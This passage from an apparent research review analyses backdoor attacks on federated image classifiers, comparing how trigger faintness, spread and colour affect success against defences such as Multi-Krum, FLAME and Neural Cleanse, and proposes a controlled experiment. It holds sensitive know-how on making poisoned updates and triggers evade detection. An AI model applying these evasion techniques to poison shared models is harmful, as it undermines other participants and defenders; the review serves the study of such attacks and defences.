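Shokri Kalisa's measurements directly support that prediction. On CIFAR-10, the malicious client's updates stood out more from the honest ones when the training trigger was fainter. The gap in Euclidean distance peaked at about 2 at intensity 15 and 3.3 at intensity 3, then disappeared in both cases. The gap in cosine distance, which depends on direction, persisted at about 0.03 at intensity 15 and 0.08 at intensity 3. A fivefold drop in intensity raised the peak Euclidean gap by only 65%, so the network probably learns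 to amplify a faint trigger in its earlier layers.

Training on a weak trigger and testing on a strong one raised attack success by 15 to 20 points under Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10, compared with using the same intensity for both. It made almost no difference under FLAME. Shokri Kalisa acknowledges that the method does not make the updates stealthier, so the gain probably comes from the stronger test trigger. The method also hides the trigger only in the training images, which only the attacker sees.

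### Spread over the image

Lian and colleagues moved the four bars of their trigger from one corner of CIFAR-10 images to all four corners. This raised the trigger's success rate after 100 rounds of honest training by only 2.3 points when every attacker taught the complete trigger, but by 28.5 points when each attacker taught one piece. Spreading out the trigger therefore helped mainly when different clients taught different parts, and attackers don't usually split warping, steganographic or learned triggers this way.

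The corner layout also affected Neural Cleanse, which Lian and colleagues used to find and remove the backdoor. After the attempted removal, the split trigger still worked on 58.4% of images and the complete trigger on 35.4%. The split trigger had led by only 7.1 points beforehand. Spreading out a trigger may therefore matter more against defences that reconstruct triggers than against those that filter updates.

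Shokri Kalisa looked for the faintest wave pattern and the faintest small square that still worked. On CIFAR-10, the wave needed an intensity of 10 and the square 30. With colour values from 0 to 1, the thesis's signal-to-noise ratios imply that the change to the image had a Euclidean norm of about 1.6 for the wave and 1.0 for the square. The wave covered the whole image, so the attacker could change each pixel less, but the total change was larger.

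*SPA* gives the most direct comparison between spread and fit with the model. Its designers kept their attack the same and used a local pattern or one blended into the whole image, and either fixed the pattern or optimised it against the model:

| Dataset | Fixed, local | Fixed, whole image | Optimised, local | Optimised, whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 54.0% | 68.1% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
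| CIFAR-100 | 69.3% | 65.3% | 93.2% | 100.0% |
| GTSRB | 80.5% | 90.2% | 99.5% | 99.6% |

On average, optimising the trigger added 27 points and spreading it over the whole image added five. The SPA paper reports that whole-image triggers did better in every configuration, but the fixed whole-image trigger did worse on CIFAR-100. These runs apparently had no defence, so they show how easily the model learns each trigger, not how well the trigger evades detection. An optimised trigger may also have fooled the model before any poisoning.

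### Fit with features the model already uses

In *Color Matters*, the designers of SABLE changed only the colour of a trigger. They put black or white masks and sunglasses on photographs of faces and trained the model to confuse black and blond hair. Two of the ten clients were malicious. The undefended runs used ordinary backdoor training, while the runs with Multi-Krum used SABLE. The table gives attack success rates:

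| Original → target hair | Trigger | Black, no defence | White, no defence | Black, Multi-Krum | White, Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black → blond | Mask | 84.7% | 91.7% | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| Black → blond | Sunglasses | 87.9% | 94.1% | 90.1% | 96.9% |
| Blond → black | Mask | 99.9% | 91.3% | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Blond → black | Sunglasses | 96.6% | 93.0% | 97.7% | 94.9% |

In all eight comparisons, the colour closer to the target hair had the higher success rate. Black and white sunglasses are equally obvious to a person and cover the same area, so neither faintness nor spread can explain the difference. But the effect is modest. Every rate is a multiple of 0.1, which would fit an average of ten measurements on 100 test images. If so, the smallest gap, 2.8 points, is about three images. The largest gap, 14.3 points, comes from a setting where the black mask's success rate had a standard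 deviation of 35 points.

The design also doesn't show whether the better colour works because it resembles the target or because it stands out from the original. White is closer to blond hair, but it also contrasts more with the black hair in the original photograph. When the change is from blond to black, the same is true of black. Starting from brown hair would help to separate the two explanations. A model without a backdoor might also be slightly more likely to classify hair as black when the person wears a black mask, but the researchers did not test this.

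Wang and colleagues, who designed EDBA, argue that a close fit also makes a backdoor easier for honest updates to erase. The colour study cannot show whether this is true because it did not measure how long the backdoor lasted after the attackers left.

### The missing experiment

Lian and colleagues list semantic, optimised and other non-patch triggers as open cases for their method. An experiment could test whether invisibility helps an attack evade federated defences by changing only the function that adds the trigger. Every run would use the same federated system, data split, compromised clients, sequence of selected clients and share of poisoned images. The attackers would tune each trigger equally and would not disguise their updates.

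Patch, warping, steganographic and learned triggers alone would not be enough, because learned noise is faint, spread out and fitted to the model all at once. Three further triggers would separate these causes:

| Comparison | What differs |
|---|---|
| Faint learned noise and strong learned noise | Faintness |
| Strong learned noise and an optimised patch with the same Euclidean norm | Spread |
| Faint learned noise and an equally faint fixed pattern over the whole image | Fit with the model |

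Nguyen and Tran's noise mode complicates comparisons with the warp because it adds correctly labelled images to the training data. Experimenters could first test the warp without the noise mode, then repeat the comparison with a matching set of correctly labelled images added for every trigger. A warp is also harder for a model to learn than a patch, so they should compare attacks that succeed equally often without a defence, as well as attacks that use equal numbers of poisoned images.

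To produce the clean model, the server would discard every update from the compromised clients, while the attacker kept refitting the learned noise to each new model. The experimenters would test every trigger on this model as a baseline. They would need a clean model for each aggregation rule, because the rule changes the model. They should also use more than one dataset, because IBA's success in *BackDFL* depended on the dataset.

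Defences that work on updates would run during training. For each one, the experimenters would record the shares of malicious and honest updates it accepts, and the model's clean accuracy. Pruning, fine-tuning, Neural Cleanse and STRIP could run on the finished models. Activation clustering could run too, because in a simulation the experimenters hold every client's images. It would show whether learned triggers produce activations that are hard to separate from the target class's.

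The experiment is feasible. Testing seven triggers and a clean model with plain averaging and eight defences that work on updates, on two datasets with six repetitions each, takes 8 × 9 × 2 × 6 = 864 training runs, slightly fewer than Lian and colleagues completed. Six repetitions are better than their five because, if a trigger made no difference, the results would still differ in the same direction in all six repetitions only 3.1% of the time, compared with 6.25% for five.

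Shokri Kalisa's measurements suggest that defences accept fewer malicious updates when the learned noise is faint than when it is strong. If faintness itself helped an attack get past the server, they should accept more.
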